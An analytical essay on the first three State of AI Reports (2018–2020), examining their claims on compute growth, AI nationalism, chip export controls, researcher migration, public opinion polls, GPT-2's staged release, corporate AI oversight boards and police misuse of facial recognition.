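# AI safety and politics in the first three State of AI Reports, 2018–2020

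## The June 2018 report: computing power, national strategies and chips

The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence that covers research, talent, industry and politics. Two London investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, published the first edition on 29 June 2018 and wrote the report together until 2022. Benaich has been its only author since 2023, according to his *State of AI Report* site. The second and third editions followed in June 2019 and October 2020. During this period, governments were starting to treat AI and the chips that run it as strategic goods.

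Benaich had a doctorate in cancer biology from Cambridge and ran a new venture firm, Air Street Capital. Hogarth had studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of hand-written rules). He had co-founded the concert service Songkick and invested in more than 30 startups.

On slide 2 of *State of AI*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) describe the deck as a "compilation of the most interesting things we've seen". Most of it consists of other people's charts and findings under one-line headings. They thank Mary Meeker for the inspiration; her annual Internet Trends deck had the same form. Her 2018 edition had come out a month earlier, and in it, according to VentureBeat's *Mary Meeker* (2018), she described China's AI effort as "focused and organized and gaining". A deck like this has no stated rule for what to include, and a heading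 can go well beyond what the chart under it shows; both problems appear in the examples below.

The report has 156 slides: 50 on research, 14 on talent, 39 on industry and 42 on politics, then eight forecasts for the following year. Slide 155 lists the authors' conflicts of interest as investors or advisers in ten startups and eight public companies, including Alphabet and NVIDIA. This disclosure is relevant to the hardware slides, but comes 130 slides after them. On slides 24 and 25, the report celebrates the growth of NVIDIA's data-centre business, then more than 100% a year, and the tenfold rise in the company's value over three years.

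### Hogarth's essay

About two weeks before the deck, Hogarth had published *AI Nationalism*, the essay whose title heads the deck's slides on national strategies. In it he predicts that governments will come to treat AI as a national strategic asset, to fund, protect and keep from rivals. Since machine learning touches every sector, he expects it to unsettle relations between states by creating vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by changing warfare, and eventually by speeding up science. He thinks the effect on science may be the deepest, because a country that used AI to get a working fusion reactor first could pull away from all the others. In his view, governments therefore have to act, and each one's actions give the rest a reason to follow. He calls this an arms race, mostly as a metaphor for a contest in which a country's gains depend partly on being ahead.

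Next he lists nine things a state can do, roughly from most to least common, starting with funding research and ending with nationalising AI companies. Blocking foreign takeovers and investments comes well down the list. He expected states to make much more use of the measures at the bottom in future. His test case is DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asks whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should now buy the lab back. The seven companies that took most of the commercial gains were all American or Chinese, and he feared that other countries would end up as dependent customers, unable to tax the profits. Clifford highlighted this idea of "AI client states" in the newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between* the week the essay appeared.

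Finally, Hogarth argues that states spend far less on AI than the big technology companies, which spent $20–30 billion in 2016 by a McKinsey estimate he cites. If governments took AI as seriously as Washington took the Manhattan Project, he argues, total investment could rise 10 to 100 times, and progress would probably speed up. He sees this as a reason to invest immediately in research that reduces the risks. He dislikes the future he predicts and would prefer AI to be a global public good under something between Wikipedia and the UN. As a stopgap, he supports protective policies in smaller countries.

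Hogarth's argument depends heavily on national interest overriding everything else, and he supplies some evidence against this himself. American-backed deals with Chinese startups rose from 5 to 20 between 2016 and 2017, and foreign shareholders owned large parts of Tencent and Alibaba. He replies that the consequences of machine learning will be big enough to outweigh such ties, which in 2018 was a guess about effects nobody had seen. From the same argument, he wrongly predicted that antitrust action against Google and Amazon would not materialise, because Washington would want them strong against China. The US government sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

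The name stuck. The New Statesman (2019) had cited his prediction by the following April, and an essay from the AI Now Institute later used the term critically, to describe talk of AI as a contest with one winner.

### Compute and the people who use it

Twenty of the fifty research slides deal with hardware. The central one is slide 14, on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Its chart runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, an increase of about 18 doublings.

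The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May, six weeks before the deck. OpenAI found a doubling every 3.4 months, so 18 doublings take a little over five years; at the two-year pace of Moore's law the same period would have brought a sevenfold rise. (The original text had 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the next day.)

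The researchers used two methods to estimate computing power, which they describe in the section of the analysis headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the length of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of capacity. For AlexNet the two methods nearly agree, giving 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second). OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. If the estimates at both ends of the comparison were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the ratio would be off by a factor of nine, or about three doublings, which is far too small an error to overturn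 the exponential trend.

The trend is narrower than slide 14 suggests. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the line tracks the experiments that used the most. The same analysis also lists important results that used very little. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, whose model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. Going by the 300,000-fold figure, AlphaGo Zero took nearly 20,000 times as much.

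Benaich and Hogarth draw a loop beside the chart: better performance brings more money, then more user data, then a bigger model, which performs better still. If that is right, the leaders pull further ahead. On slide 20 they add that the cost of renting chips means "progress is limited by financial resources". But they only assert the loop, and the example next to it fits badly, because AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself and needed no user data. The loop describes a search engine or an advertising business much better. It is also hard to reconcile with Hogarth's essay, where he argues that smaller states could in theory compete on compute because the bills are small next to a government's budget. Even if those states bought the chips, they could not buy a billion users to supply the data.

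The deck takes its figures for the supply of researchers from Element AI, a Montreal company, which estimated that there were 22,000 AI researchers and engineers with doctorates (slide 57) and 5,000 "high-level" researchers (slide 58). Such estimates depend almost entirely on how a researcher is defined. Hogarth guesses in the essay that 700 people can contribute at the leading edge. Tencent's count, which includes employees of AI companies, is 78,700 experts in the United States and 39,200 in China, and the two countries' shares of the total imply that there are nearly 300,000 worldwide.

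The deck has little on talent flow, the movement of researchers between countries or between universities and companies, beyond a heading that calls America the hub. It has more on the concentration of talent. At the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 6.3% of papers had an author from Google or DeepMind, and the next slide shows that share doubling. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) note on the web page for *State of AI Report 2018* that this measures presence on accepted papers, not the workforce. Pay at DeepMind also suggests concentration, with staff costs of $138 million for 400 people, or $345,000 each.

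### Bias, black boxes and hidden pedestrians

Slides 40 to 50 are the closest the deck comes to a chapter on safety, and they begin with bias. When Google Translate turned English sentences into Turkish, which has a gender-neutral pronoun, and then back into English, it swapped the genders. Vision systems trained mostly on images of lighter-skinned people made offensive mistakes about darker-skinned people. Benaich and Hogarth attribute such errors mainly to training data that leaves some people out or has prejudiced labels.

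The report next covers models whose workings nobody can explain. One remedy is to highlight the pixels that led a model to answer "dog" and check whether it was right for the wrong reason. Another is to change one input at a time and measure how much the error grows.

The last three slides cover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A faint layer of noise makes a model label a panda as a gibbon. A printed patch makes a vision system identify a toaster wherever the patch appears. Slide 50, the only one with "safety" in its heading, shows an attack that stops a system from detecting pedestrians at a zebra crossing. The authors connect this attack to self-driving cars.

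In all of these cases the system makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. No slide covers alignment, the separate problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is odd because slide 4 defines AI by the ambition to "emulate and then exceed the full range of human cognition". Relevant material was available. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) lists that year's output from one Oxford group, including a research agenda for AI governance, a paper on policy for superintelligent machines and a report on malicious use that more than 50 news outlets covered. Hogarth links to a malicious-use report in his essay. Slide 14 takes its 300,000-fold figure from an OpenAI analysis that ends by calling it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today", but the deck omits that sentence.

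The report gives slightly more space to misuse by people. According to slide 150, cheap synthetic video will help propagandists. Two slides in the industry chapter deal with dual use, meaning the use of one technology for both civilian and military or repressive purposes. According to slide 81, China had 170 million surveillance cameras in late 2017 and would have 400 million three years later, with computer vision software to analyze the footage. Hogarth's example of the same technology going abroad is Zimbabwe, which agreed in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou, in return for access to its facial recognition.

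Slide 82 is about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to analyse drone footage, with Google and the startup Clarifai among its suppliers. Benaich and Hogarth wrongly write that over 4,500 Google employees "signed a petition to quit" if the company carried on. In their letter, the employees asked Google's chief executive to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. They did not threaten to resign, though about a dozen people did leave. In his own essay, Hogarth writes more accurately that more than 4,000 employees protested and that Google decided not to renew the contract.

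### Polls and jobs

The politics chapter opens with two American surveys. In the first, which the Pew Research Center ran in May 2017 with 4,135 adults, 18% said they knew someone who had lost a job, pay or hours to automation. The second is a Brookings poll of 1,535 internet users from May 2018, and the deck's headings overstate its results. According to slide 119, the public expects that AI "represents a threat to human beings", but 32% thought so, 24% did not, and 44% did not know or gave no answer. According to slide 121, Americans believe that their country leads the world in AI, but only 21% picked the United States, against 19% for Japan and 15% for China.

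Clifford, reviewing the deck that week, noticed that "don't know" was almost always the most popular answer. It came first on six of the ten Brookings questions, which is still a lot. (He was a friendly reader: Hogarth thanks him in the essay, and he counted six startups from his own programme in the slides.)

The report's labour-market charts show unemployment at a 17-year low, stagnation in routine jobs and a fall in labour's share of income. The report says it is "hard to say for now" how much of this automation had caused, and lists offshoring, weaker unions and demographic shifts among the confounding factors. It then describes basic-income trials, such as Finland's payment of €560 a month to 2,000 people, as a possible response if the pessimists about automation are right.

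### Five national strategies

Slides 139 to 143 carry the heading "AI Nationalism" and summarise one government plan each.

| Government | Announced | Money | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | July 2017 | $2.1 billion AI park in Beijing | A $150 billion AI industry by 2030 |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion over 5 years | Open up state-held data, such as health records |
| South Korea | March 2016, May 2018 | $2 billion to 2022; $1 billion for chips to 2029 | Six institutes; "the global top 4 by 2022" |
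| European Commission | April 2018 | Own spending up to €1.5 billion through 2020; a call for €20 billion in investment | Ethical guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| United Kingdom | April 2018 | £603 million, plus £300 million from industry | 8,000 computer science teachers; 1,000 PhDs by 2025 |

These sums are not directly comparable. China's $150 billion is a target for an industry's yearly output, which Brookings, writing up its poll, mistook for money China had "committed". The €20 billion is a sum the Commission asked for. The Beijing park is a poor proxy for Chinese spending, since the city of Tianjin alone had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan, according to *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (Ding, 2018).

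### Did the US lead on everything but data?

Slide 144 is headed "For now, US leads China on almost every measure other than data". The source is very probably the same report by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford. Ding writes that China "trails the U.S. in every driver except for access to data", and Hogarth quotes the report and thanks him in the essay. Axios also covered the finding in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018).

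Ding built an index from four drivers of AI development. For each he took one or more proxies, expressed each country's figure as a percentage of the world total, and gave the four drivers equal weight. Averaging his proxies within each driver reproduces his result:

| Driver | Proxies | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding of makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
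| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; papers at one large conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial | AI companies; investment 2012–16; startup funding 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

China leads only on data, which Ding measured by the number of people with phones because he could not find a figure for America's share of the world's data. He also calculated how much more important data would have to be than each other driver for the two countries to tie. He wrote "over four times", but his own equation gives a bit more than five. He called the index a first cut and asked readers to look at relative sizes rather than exact scores.

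The deck's "almost" also matters, because Chinese startups received 48% of the world's AI startup funding in 2017, compared with 38% for American ones, and China had passed the US in the volume of AI research in 2014. Ding's analysis suggests that the US was well ahead overall, with its widest lead in chips, though the size of the lead depended on what was measured.

### Chips and blocked takeovers

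The chapter then turns to chips. Slide 145 reports that the US was making more use of CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of US companies on security grounds. Slide 146 reports that two important semiconductor deals had been blocked in the past year. The next three slides, marked "Why", explain that China's chip imports had reached $260 billion a year, that its own chip industry was small next to America's, and that it had been buying foreign chip companies to catch up.

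The first steps of the argument are well supported. Hogarth notes that China was spending more on semiconductor imports than on oil. Ding reports that domestic production met less than 13% of Chinese demand, and that none of the ten largest Chinese chipmakers specialised in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training ran. This dependence on foreign chips gave the Chinese government good reason to buy abroad.

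The last link is weaker, because only one of the two blocked deals clearly had a Chinese buyer. In September 2017 the White House stopped a state-backed Chinese fund from buying an American chip company, only the fourth time a president had blocked a purchase on security grounds. The other deal is presumably the $117 billion bid for Qualcomm by Broadcom, then based in Singapore, which President Trump stopped in March 2018. The US government worried that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let Huawei take the lead, so its concern was Chinese competition rather than a Chinese purchase.

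All five slides are about who may own chip companies, not who may buy the chips, although one of the eight forecasts is that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers will become part of the trade war. The United States was already using export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. Ding mentions an American ban on selling Intel's high-powered Xeon processors to China.

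## The June 2019 report: export controls, surveillance and GPT-2

The second report, *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019), came out on 28 June 2019. It kept the form of the first deck but gave China its own chapter. Its reviewers included people who worked on AI policy, among them Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Jade Leung of the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

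Their help probably explains why this deck has more material than the first on who controls AI companies and what they release. But both reviewers had ties to that material. The politics chapter covers OpenAI's board and OpenAI's decision to withhold a language model. It also uses a survey from Leung's centre, and the survey's acknowledgements include her and Clark. Clark had also commented on Hogarth's essay about AI nationalism the year before, as Hogarth notes in the essay.

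### A China chapter about business

The China chapter (slides 119–129) is mostly commercial. It covers facial-recognition payments, AI on farms and in warehouses, patents, and the quality of Chinese research. The politics chapter covers the rivalry with the United States. Benaich explained why China had its own chapter in an interview with ZDNet, which WordLift reposted as *AI applications, chips, deep tech, and geopolitics in 2019* (2019). He said that China's consumer internet had already split off from the one outside, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had far more influence in China than Google, Amazon or Facebook.

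Because the report covers facial recognition as a way to pay in the China chapter and as a way to track a minority in the politics chapter, a reader could easily miss that the technology is much the same.

The patent slides are more careful than most of the 2018 deck. Chinese groups held the most patents, but only 23% of those in 2017 were "invention patents", which Chinese examiners check for novelty and inventiveness before granting. Utility models, which cover smaller technical improvements, and design patents, which cover a product's appearance, face a much lighter check. Benaich and Hogarth add that owners had stopped paying to maintain 91% of five-year-old design patents and 61% of five-year-old utility models. The 91% has little to do with AI, because design patents don't protect algorithms. The 61% is better evidence that many filings had little commercial value. The slides make the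 headline figure less impressive but don't show who was ahead, because 23% of a very large total can still be a large number.

According to slide 129, the impact of Chinese research was starting to catch up with that of American research. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) found that American papers still had about 50% more citation impact than Chinese ones. Benaich told ZDNet that Tsinghua and Peking universities had reached the world's top 20 for computer science and engineering, but American and European universities filled most of the other places.

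Chips were China's main weakness, as in the first deck. Benaich said that China spent seven times as much on importing semiconductors as it earned from exporting them. He pointed to the government's $140 billion "Big Fund" as a sign that it meant to narrow this deficit, and he expected Chinese technology companies to buy more European chipmakers.

### Controls on machine learning itself

The 2018 report's slides on US restrictions covered who could own chip companies. The 2019 politics chapter adds a proposal to control exports of machine learning. On 19 November 2018, the US Commerce Department published a list of 14 groups of "emerging technologies" whose export it might restrict, including AI and machine learning. The department asked for comments but included no rule.

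A broad rule would have covered more than shipments abroad. Under American law, a company in California that passes controlled know-how to a foreign employee has exported it, so a lab might have needed a license before a Chinese engineer could work on its models. But the same law generally exempts published information, and machine learning researchers publish a great deal, so a control would have applied mainly to companies' unpublished work. The department's first control aimed specifically at AI, in January 2020, covered only certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images.

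Benaich and Hogarth also report trouble over US sanctions at CVPR, a computer vision conference that drew about 9,200 people in 2019, according to the AI Index. The November proposal had not yet produced a rule, so it cannot have been the cause. But the episode shows that such restrictions fit poorly in a field whose researchers present their results at open international meetings.

Another slide records the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, also helped pay for the Oxford survey in the same chapter. Policy research on AI was growing quickly in 2019, but a few donors paid for much of it.

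### Surveillance, drones and a withheld model

The dual-use slides are more specific than those of 2018, which were mostly about the number of cameras. They describe surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities were using facial recognition and other systems to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. They also mention nine papers co-authored by Western academics. Co-authorship is weak evidence that a particular paper helped the police, but it suggests that Chinese surveillance was not purely a Chinese product. Export controls would have done little about this, since the results were public.

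The June 2019 report also returns to Project Maven, which the Pentagon was using to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Staff protests led Google not to renew its contract, but within a year Anduril, a defence startup co-founded by the virtual-reality entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, had taken up work on the programme.

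GPT-2 raised a different problem, because the developer itself was worried about misuse. OpenAI announced this language model on 14 February 2019, after training it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the trained model and releasing a much smaller one. AI researchers normally shared such models. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that most of the academic specialists who responded were hostile, arguing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

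The report came out partway through OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI had released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February and one with 355 million in May. A version with 774 million followed in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019). In November the company released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and noted in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that other groups had released larger models since August.

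The delay lasted about nine months, and its effect is hard to judge. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but that could mean either that the caution had worked or that the critics were right that there was little to fear. The better argument for the delay is that OpenAI wanted to practise a staged release before anyone had a model for which it really mattered. Competitors limited the value of that too, since withholding a model only works until another lab publishes a similar one.

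The deck offers Responsible AI Licenses as another approach, in which developers who publish code forbid certain harmful uses of it. Benaich and Hogarth doubt that anyone could enforce the terms, and they seem right. The developer would have to learn what a user was doing with the code, perhaps in secret and in another country, and then sue, which would do little to deter a police force in Xinjiang.

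### Expensive compute and mobile researchers

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates the first deck's argument that money limits progress. Training it took an estimated $26 million of compute. Outsiders usually base such estimates on the public price of renting chips, but DeepMind's parent company makes its own, so the real cost was probably lower. A university would have paid closer to the full price.

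In *Issue #71* of his newsletter, Clifford called the deck "superb" and singled out this centralisation of leading work in a few organisations. He noted that the best-paid researchers now earned close to $1 million a year, and he saw growing structural barriers to reversing the trend. The reviewer for Sifted, a news site about European startups, was less impressed and thought the deck confirmed much of what its readers already knew. The reviewer also worried about concentration, and blamed regulators for letting the big companies buy the most promising startups.

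The deck's map of talent flow comes from the second yearly survey by Element AI (2019). The company counted 22,400 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2018. It acknowledged that this count could miss independent researchers and people in private labs and think tanks, according to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. The total can't be compared with the 22,000 in the first deck to measure growth, because the earlier figure was an estimate of people with doctorates.

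VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) reported that about a third of the researchers worked outside the country where they took their PhD. Canada, the UK and Switzerland were "platform countries", which attract many foreign researchers and also lose many of those they train. Benaich was optimistic about this position and told ZDNet that Britain "looks set to be the AI R&D lab of the world". Yet his evidence included Facebook's purchase of Bloomsbury AI and Lyft's of Blue Vision Labs, and American ownership of a country's labs is close to what Hogarth had feared a year earlier.

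### Three attempts at oversight

If a few companies do the leading work, it matters who supervises them. The deck has three cases, and Clifford concluded from it that no successful model of supervision existed yet.

Google's attempt was the shortest-lived. On 26 March 2019, Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight outsiders to a council that would meet four times that year and advise on matters such as facial recognition. Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

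DeepMind's health panel had lasted longer and had more access. Its nine reviewers could look broadly at the company's health work without signing non-disclosure agreements (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). Its chair, Julian Huppert, called this "very unusual and brave" for a commercial company. The reviewers were free to criticise, but they had no power to keep the panel going when DeepMind disbanded it after Google took over the health business.

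In March 2019, OpenAI built oversight into its legal structure by setting up a company with capped returns for investors and employees, controlled by its nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and those directors couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The deck highlights the board's small size. The rules on stakes and voting covered the directors' own financial interests but not pressure from other people. After the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its early commitments.

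### What Americans thought

The politics chapter again uses American opinion polls. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the survey from Leung's centre. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and the researchers preregistered their analysis. Each person rated how much they trusted five organisations, drawn at random from 15, to develop AI, and did the same for managing it.

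University researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) were the most trusted to develop AI. More people had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI (41%) than in the federal government (26%). Facebook ranked last for both developing and managing it. Respondents gave these answers nearly ten months before Google's council collapsed.

The deck's result on military AI comes from a separate Brookings poll, which slide 94 dates to August 2017, a year too early. Of 2,000 internet users, 30% wanted AI technologies for warfare and 39% did not. When respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing them, support rose to 45%, still short of a majority, and opposition fell to 25%. Hogarth predicts in his essay that governments will react the same way.

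The Oxford survey suggests that the wording matters. Zhang and Dafoe told people that an arms race with China was beginning and mentioned the drawbacks of each policy. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the US should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers, and many saw no conflict between the two. The researchers tested three short news articles. Only one, which quoted Elon Musk and described the risk of a catastrophic war, reduced support for more military investment.

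The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as machines being able to do nearly all the tasks that matter to today's economy better than the median person at each task. The definition excludes tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. Benaich and Hogarth reported this answer in their slide title as "just 9 years off".

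People gave the technology a 54% chance of existing by 2028, which is only slightly better than even. Opinions also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the chance at 30% or lower and a quarter at 70% or higher. The title omits all this uncertainty, though it has some basis as a rough midpoint, because Zhang and Dafoe's own way of combining the forecasts reaches 50% in 2026.

The 54% may also be less reliable than it looks. Zhang and Dafoe replaced "don't know" answers with the average, which was also 54%, so the median respondent may have given no forecast. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had estimated that the probability would reach 50% in 2061, under a stricter definition that required machines to beat all humans at every task.

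## The October 2020 report: costly models, migrant researchers, facial recognition and Taiwan's chips

The third report came out on 1 October 2020 and had 177 slides. A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Several slides in the research chapter deal with what such models cost and who could afford them.

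On slide 11, Benaich and Hogarth report that only 15% of AI papers came with their code, a share that had hardly improved since mid-2016. They say big companies often could not release their code because it depended on private infrastructure, and conclude that this "points to centralization of AI talent and compute as a huge problem". That conclusion is a bit of a leap, because the largest companies write far fewer than 85% of papers, so most of the missing code must come from others. The slides on cost are better evidence of centralization.

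### What GPT-3 cost

Under the rule of thumb on slide 17, $1 per 1,000 parameters, GPT-3 would have cost $175 million. But Benaich and Hogarth also write that the model could have cost "tens of millions" and that experts thought $10 million was likely.

The rule probably comes from *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020), which estimated that one training run of Google's T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, cost well over $1.3 million at list prices. The whole project, including repeated runs and hundreds of smaller trial models, may have cost $10 million. That comes to 91 cents per 1,000 parameters, close to the deck's rate of $1. The single run comes to 12 cents per 1,000 parameters, which would put GPT-3 at about $21 million, in line with the deck's "tens of millions". The deck seems to have taken its rate from the project figure and its total from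 the single-run figure.

Neither rate carries over well to other models. By the same estimates, one training run cost about 2 cents per 1,000 parameters for a model with 110 million parameters, and about 5 cents for one with 1.5 billion. The cost also depends on how much text the model processes in training, which a price per parameter leaves out. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) puts GPT-3's training at over $4.6 million, or less than 3 cents per 1,000 parameters. The experts' $10 million therefore seems the most sensible number on the slide, especially if it included trial runs. Few universities could have spent that on one model. According to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

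### Cheaper results and bigger bills

Slide 22 seems to show the opposite. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had halved every 16 months since 2012, a 38-fold fall over seven years.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained AlexNet and a series of later designs, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The number fell 44-fold between AlexNet and EfficientNet, a 2019 design that needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass. The fall would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes, when it was nearly as accurate as after the full 90.

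Both trends can hold because one concerns the cost of matching an old result and the other the cost of producing the newest. A lab that learns to get more out of each chip can save money, but the leading labs trained larger models instead. Hernandez and Brown calculate the combined effect. Each unit of compute did about 25 times more in 2018 than in 2012, so they multiply the 300,000-fold rise on the first deck's chart by 25 to get an effective increase of 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate speculative because it applies a gain measured on image recognition to very different systems. Benaich and Hogarth (2020) also distinguish the two costs on the web page for *State of AI Report 2020*.

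As a result, universities could cheaply repeat the breakthrough of 2012 but found it increasingly hard to match the most advanced models. Better algorithms helped every lab, but they did little to help a lab keep up if it could not afford the chips its competitors were buying.

The efficiency trend also weakens a claim on slide 19, where Benaich and Hogarth write that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 1% would cost "over one hundred billion billion dollars" without major breakthroughs. Three slides later they show that algorithms had been improving steadily for years. Still, if the cost halved every 16 months, it would take nearly 60 years to fall to $10 million. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a faster pace, one halving about every nine months, with a range of under four months to 25. At nine months, the same fall would still take over 30 years.

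The deck's only example of a small model beating a large one is ConveRT. It was a fraction of the size of Google's BERT and did far better at picking the right reply in a conversation. Benaich discloses 152 slides later that he and his firm held shares in PolyAI, the London company that developed ConveRT.

### Where researchers came from and where they stayed

The talent chapter has much better data than the first two decks, which relied on Element AI's counts. Its main source is MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which studied people with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, the field's largest research conference. MacroPolo's parent, the Paulson Institute (2020), credits the work to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee. They recorded where authors took their first degrees, did graduate work and held jobs, and tracked 675 people, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*.

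Of these authors, 29% earned their first degree in China. Benaich and Hogarth write that 54% of that group moved to the United States, while MacroPolo found that about 56% were living there and 34% were in China. The group has about 200 people, so the two-point difference is about four researchers. Benaich and Hogarth may have counted where people first moved after graduating, while MacroPolo counted where they were living at the time of its study.

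Most foreign researchers who did graduate work in the US stayed there. According to the deck, 88% of the Chinese researchers stayed and 10% went home, while 85% of other foreign graduates stayed. These rates could be too high because they leave out anyone who went home and stopped publishing at NeurIPS. But slide 76 also cites CSET, which found that 92% of international AI doctoral graduates worked in the US afterwards and that 80% intended to stay if they could. The two studies covered different groups and had similar results, so the finding is fairly solid.

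The heading on slide 75, that most top AI researchers in the US "were not trained in America", is a misreading of the data, because the chart counts first degrees. MacroPolo found that most of the foreign researchers had come for graduate school, so American universities did train them at the stage that matters most for research.

MacroPolo also calculated that if the US removed every researcher who had come from China, it would lose 29% of its top group, and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. The deck illustrates the same risk with President Trump's suspension of H-1B work visas, which hundreds of universities opposed.

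### When professors leave

Researchers were also moving from universities to companies. Google, DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft hired 52 AI professors between 2004 and 2018, according to slide 64, and 41 professors left for industry in 2018 alone. Slide 66 reports that four to six years after tenured professors left, graduates were 4% less likely to start an AI company.

The finding comes from an early version of a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin. According to *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021), that version covered 363 graduates of 69 North American universities who had founded 177 startups. The deck wrongly places all the universities in the US. The later version, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022), covers 504 founders from 84 universities.

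They used LinkedIn to find 211 professors who had left fully or partly, and calculated the share of AI faculty each university lost in the years before a class graduated. They compared that share with the number of graduates in the class who later founded AI companies, controlling for lasting differences between universities, differences between years and changes in a department's ranking. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures by tenured staff four to six years before graduation was associated with a drop of nearly 5% in founders. The deck doesn't mention that the figure is for a one-standard-deviation increase, so a reader could take the 4% for the effect of any departure. An average university in the sample produced only two AI founders every three years, so the loss at each was small.

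Professors did not leave at random, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. A company that hires professors from a department may also start recruiting its students, and a graduate with a very good job offer has less reason to start a business. Gofman and Jin reply that this effect should appear within three years, whereas the one they found appears after four to six. They found no matching fall in other software startups from the same universities, which counts against a general decline there. They also found no sign that the best doctoral students had gone elsewhere. Gofman reports no measurable effect where a university replaced the professor with someone of similar standing, as one would expect if the loss of teaching were the cause.

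This makes lost teaching the most likely explanation, but recruiters could take years to build ties with a department, so the rival explanation remains possible. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) had summarised the early version as showing a "negative causal effect". Benaich and Hogarth described it better, writing "correlate" and mentioning a debate about how much it mattered. Gofman and Jin (2024) published the final version in the *Journal of Finance*.

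### Facial recognition in police hands

In the 2018 deck, the slides on bias were mostly about systems that failed in tests. By 2020 such failures had led to arrests. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver after software matched him to a man in a phone video, though Oliver has tattoos on his arms and the man in the video had none. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams because software had matched his driving-licence photo to blurry security footage. According to a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), they kept him in a cell overnight without explanation. The software was wrong both times, but officers also failed to check the matches, even though Oliver's tattoos would have ruled him out.

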